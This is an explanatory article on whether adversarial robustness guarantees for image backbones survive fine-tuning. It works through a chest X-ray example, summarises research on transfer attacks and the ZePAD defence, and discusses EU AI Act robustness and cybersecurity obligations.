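Here Θ is a set of possible weights, X is a set of images, and P is a property, such as "the answer for x + δ is the same as for x". Fine-tuning changes the weights to θ′, and the new task has its own images, X′. The guarantee still applies if θ′ is in Θ, every image in X′ is in X, and the attacker's perturbation δ stays within ε. If any of these conditions fails, the property may still hold, but it needs a new proof.

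### Five kinds of guarantee

| What the developer publishes | What it covers | What still holds after adaptation | What the adapter has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates for test images | One set of weights and the listed images | Nothing, once the weights change | Certify the new network on its own images |
| A limit built into the architecture | Every weight setting that the design allows, and every image | The limit, even after full fine-tuning | Keep training within the design, limit the new head and measure the gaps between scores |
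| A bound on the features of a frozen backbone | One backbone, any linear head and the images in the proof | The bound, for those images | Check that the bound covers the new images and that the head's margins are large enough |
| A smoothing procedure | Any classifier and any image | The theorem and the method | Count the votes and calculate the radii again |
| A robust accuracy | One network, one test set and one attack | Nothing | Attack the adapted model |

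Certificates are the most precise of these guarantees but the least portable, because Θ contains only one set of weights. Even before fine-tuning, a certificate for one of the developer's test images doesn't cover a picture that a user takes later, so the user has to compute a new one. For the user, a published certified accuracy is a forecast of how often certification will succeed on similar images, and after fine-tuning it can be a very poor forecast. Developers can make Θ larger in advance by certifying a range of weights, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did, but so far this works best when only the last layer changes.

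Of the guarantees in the table, only a limit built into the architecture can still hold after full fine-tuning without any new calculation. It doesn't show that any particular answer is safe, though, because the scores on the new task may be close together.

With smoothing, the radius depends on the adapted classifier's votes, so a developer who reports a typical radius of 0.5 on one task does not guarantee any radius on another.

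Robust accuracy isn't a guarantee even for the original network, because a stronger attack may lower it. It can still help someone choose between backbones, but what it predicts about the adapted model depends on how the backbone is adapted. For example, the CIFAR-100 backbone of Nern and colleagues kept far more robustness on CIFAR-10 with linear probing than with full fine-tuning.

### A bound for photographs, used on X-rays

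The bound on a frozen backbone's features is the easiest guarantee to misapply. Suppose a developer proves, for each of 50,000 photographs, that no change of up to 1/255 can move the features by more than 2.0. A hospital then downloads the backbone, freezes it and trains a linear head to classify chest X-rays as "pneumonia" or "clear".

On one X-ray, "pneumonia" leads by 3.0, and the head's rows for the two classes differ by a vector of length 1.2. By the margin condition, the answer can't change unless the features move by at least 3.0 / 1.2 = 2.5. Since 2.0 is less than 2.5, the hospital appears to have a certificate. The argument relies on four premises:

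1. The backbone is the one that the developer analysed.
2. The bound of 2.0 covers this X-ray.
3. An attack on the X-ray file changes the backbone's input by at most 1/255.
4. The margin is large enough for the bound.

The first premise holds if the hospital has frozen everything in the backbone, including the stored averages in any batch normalisation layers. The second premise fails even before the hospital trains anything, because the developer's proof covers 50,000 photographs and the X-ray isn't one of them.

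The features of X-rays may still move by 2.0 or less, but sensitivity can be far greater on unfamiliar images. The ImageNet backbone of Nern and colleagues was about 42 times as sensitive on greyscale pictures of clothing as on ImageNet, and the same ratio would turn 2.0 into 84. The increase may be smaller for X-rays than for the clothing pictures, which were tiny and had to be enlarged about ninefold, but the hospital can't assume so.

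The hospital can test the bound on unlabelled X-rays, using an attack designed to move the features as far as possible. If an allowed change moves the features of even one X-ray by more than 2.0, the bound established on photographs does not hold for X-rays. If the attack finds no such X-ray, the hospital has useful evidence for the bound but no proof. Proof requires either an upper bound calculated for each X-ray or an encoder, such as a smoothed one, with a limit on feature movement that applies to every possible image.

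Even if the hospital obtains such a bound, the third premise can fail because of how the hospital prepares the images. X-ray files often distinguish 4,096 levels of grey, and software commonly selects a narrower range to increase the contrast. If the hospital stretches 1,000 of those levels over the full brightness range, a change of 16 levels in the file, about 1/255 of the file's scale, becomes about 4/255 at the backbone's input. A bound for 1/255 at the input then covers changes of just under 4 levels in the file. The hospital has to decide which change an attacker could make and calculate the bound for the corresponding change at the input. Copying the grey picture into the three colour channels doesn't cause this problem, because the bound already covers making the same small change in every channel.

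The fourth premise concerns the head. If the bound for this X-ray is 6.0, a tolerance of 2.5 is too small for the hospital to certify it. Training the head for larger margins relative to the row differences might help. A more complicated head might classify X-rays better, but the theorems of Nern and colleagues cover only linear heads. The hospital would also need a limit on how much the new layers can enlarge a movement of the features.

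The hospital then has to measure how often the whole argument succeeds. If 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen X-rays meet the condition, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that at least 86% of future X-rays from the same source will meet it. The bound doesn't show which ones will, so the hospital has to check the condition for each patient, which it can do without knowing the right diagnosis. A new X-ray machine would count as a new source and require a new sample.

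The certificate only rules out a change of answer, and an unchanged answer can still be wrong, so the hospital also needs to know the clean accuracy. If that is too low, the natural remedy is to unfreeze the backbone. The first premise is then false, and the developer's bound no longer applies.

A developer who wants to help users like the hospital should publish the code that calculates the bound as well as the result for photographs. The hospital can do little with the figure of 2.0, but it could use the code to calculate a figure for its own images.

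### Attacks prepared on a public backbone

Attackers can download a public backbone too. Without knowing the hospital's images or the head it trained, an attacker can search in advance for changes to an image that move the backbone's features a long way. If the hospital keeps the backbone frozen, the same change to the same image moves the features in its model by exactly as much.

Fine-tuning the backbone may not protect much against attacks found before adaptation. If it moves the features of every image by at most D, then by the triangle inequality, a change to an image that used to move its features by m still moves them by at least m − 2D. For example, if m is 10 and D is 2, the features still move by at least 6. Whether this changes the model's prediction depends on the head and on the direction of the movement. An attack can succeed without a proof that it will, but even a small change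 to the weights leaves the defender without a proof of robustness.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, tested this kind of attack. Their attacker had a public encoder but not its pretraining data, and did not know the encoder's later task. They made patterns that each work on many images, some faint and some confined to a small visible patch, and these misled classifiers built on encoders from fourteen pretraining methods. The patterns remained effective after full fine-tuning, which fits Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from ImageNet backbones.

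The evidence is limited because the encoders were small, almost none had robust training, and full fine-tuning was tested on encoders from only one of the fourteen methods. Zhou and colleagues tried one adversarially trained encoder. The faint patterns were slightly less effective against it, but stronger versions still succeeded, and the patches were just as effective. A guarantee for small changes to every pixel doesn't cover a patch, which can change a few pixels completely.

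Defences against prepared attacks have tended to lower clean accuracy. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* reports that Gen-AF, a 2024 method, raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. The paper, from February 2026, proposes ZePAD, a defence meant to avoid this loss and to need only one round of adversarial tuning for many tasks.

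ZePAD combines three encoders. The user takes two public encoders from different pretraining methods and fine-tunes them on attacked images. These two tend to have different weaknesses, so fooling both should be harder than fooling one. The user trains the third encoder on clean local images. Each encoder has its own head, and the system decides according to how confident each one is. The clean-trained encoder is usually more confident on unaltered images, and the other two on attacked ones.

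The paper tests ZePAD with 11 pretraining methods and six datasets. Its abstract reports that clean accuracy improved by 29.20% and robust accuracy by 73.86% in certain cases, though the introduction gives the second figure as 73.05%. Average clean-accuracy results are more informative than these selected cases, and this table gives some of them for encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10.

| New task | Baseline: clean accuracy | ZePAD: clean accuracy |
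|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.34% | 93.57% |
| STL10 (ten kinds of animal and vehicle) | 82.63% | 82.51% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 79.18% | 94.51% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 66.41% | 94.59% |

On average, the defence barely lowered clean accuracy on any of these tasks, although for one pretraining method it lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 3.83 points. The large gains came on tasks unlike the pretraining data. They are probably due more to the third encoder, which learns from the new task's images, than to the defence against attacks. The adversarial tuning in this comparison also used the same dataset as the new task, so the comparison doesn't test the claim that one round of tuning is enough for many tasks.

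ZePAD's robust accuracy was measured against an attacker who knows only the public encoders. An attacker with access to the complete system could look for input changes that make the clean-trained encoder confidently wrong, and a decision based on confidence might then favour the wrong answer. The hospital could reasonably use ZePAD against attacks prepared on the public encoders, but it would have to run three encoders for every X-ray and would still have no certificate.

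### Who has to check under EU law

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that people build with them. Since 2 August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose models have had to document their models and give information to those who build on them. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on who counts as a provider of these models. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but they will guide enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

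Under these guidelines, someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high threshold that most fine-tuning won't reach. Those who reach it must document only their modification and the new training data. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that if they don't know the original compute, they may use a third of the Act's general thresholds instead. For a model without systemic risk, that is a third of 10²³ floating point operations.

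Robustness can change with far less training. In the run Pan tracked, a network lost three quarters of its robust accuracy within 100 training batches. Schlarmann and colleagues made CLIP's encoder much more robust with about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The Commission's threshold is about 170 times higher, so a company could remove most of a model's robustness, or add a good deal, while staying far below it.

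Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the compute threshold as an indicative test for a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A modification that uses little compute may fall below the threshold, but that does not mean the original model's robustness results still apply.

Many of the backbones in the experiments above would fall outside the rules for general-purpose models. Under the guidelines, a model usually qualifies if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, images or video, and a plain image classifier can't generate any of these. Providers of qualifying models must explain the model's capabilities and limitations to those who build on it. This information could include the images and attack sizes that a robustness guarantee covers, but the European Commission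 doesn't list them among the required contents. Providers of free and open-source models may be exempt from supplying this information, unless the model has systemic risk.

The rules for finished systems are more relevant to the hospital. Article 15 of the Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many used in areas such as employment, credit and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle.

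In the EU AI Act, "robustness" mostly means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, while adversarial examples come under cybersecurity. Article 15 requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err and tampering with pretrained components. It doesn't specify a perturbation size, an attack or a minimum robust accuracy, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, but the article doesn't explicitly require a figure for accuracy under attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies legal difficulties in these provisions and questions how developers can put them into practice, given the findings of machine-learning research.

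Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and credit assessment
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that fall under the product safety laws in Annex I

The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of the second group. If the hospital's classifier counts as a high-risk medical device, the later date would apply to it.

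Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under these rules only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Whether the rules apply to an older system could therefore depend on whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. A short round of fine-tuning may look minor to the developer and still remove most of the system's robustness.

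Defenders of the compute threshold can reply that it doesn't need to track robustness, because the provider of the finished system has to test it anyway. Someone whose fine-tuning falls below the threshold is still the provider of their own AI system, as CMS notes, and Article 15 applies to a high-risk system however little compute its fine-tuning took. This is a good argument, because the hospital knows its images, its model's head and what an attacker could alter, and the backbone's developer knows none of these. Making the developer responsible for every adaptation would require a guarantee that nobody can give in advance.

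The argument is weaker for systems outside the high-risk category, because Article 15 doesn't oblige anyone to test them. A duty to test also doesn't give the hospital the means to do it well. The hospital needs the backbone's weights to calculate a feature bound. If the developer offers the backbone only as an online service, the hospital can still smooth the complete classifier and count its votes, but that could mean paying for 100,000 queries per X-ray.
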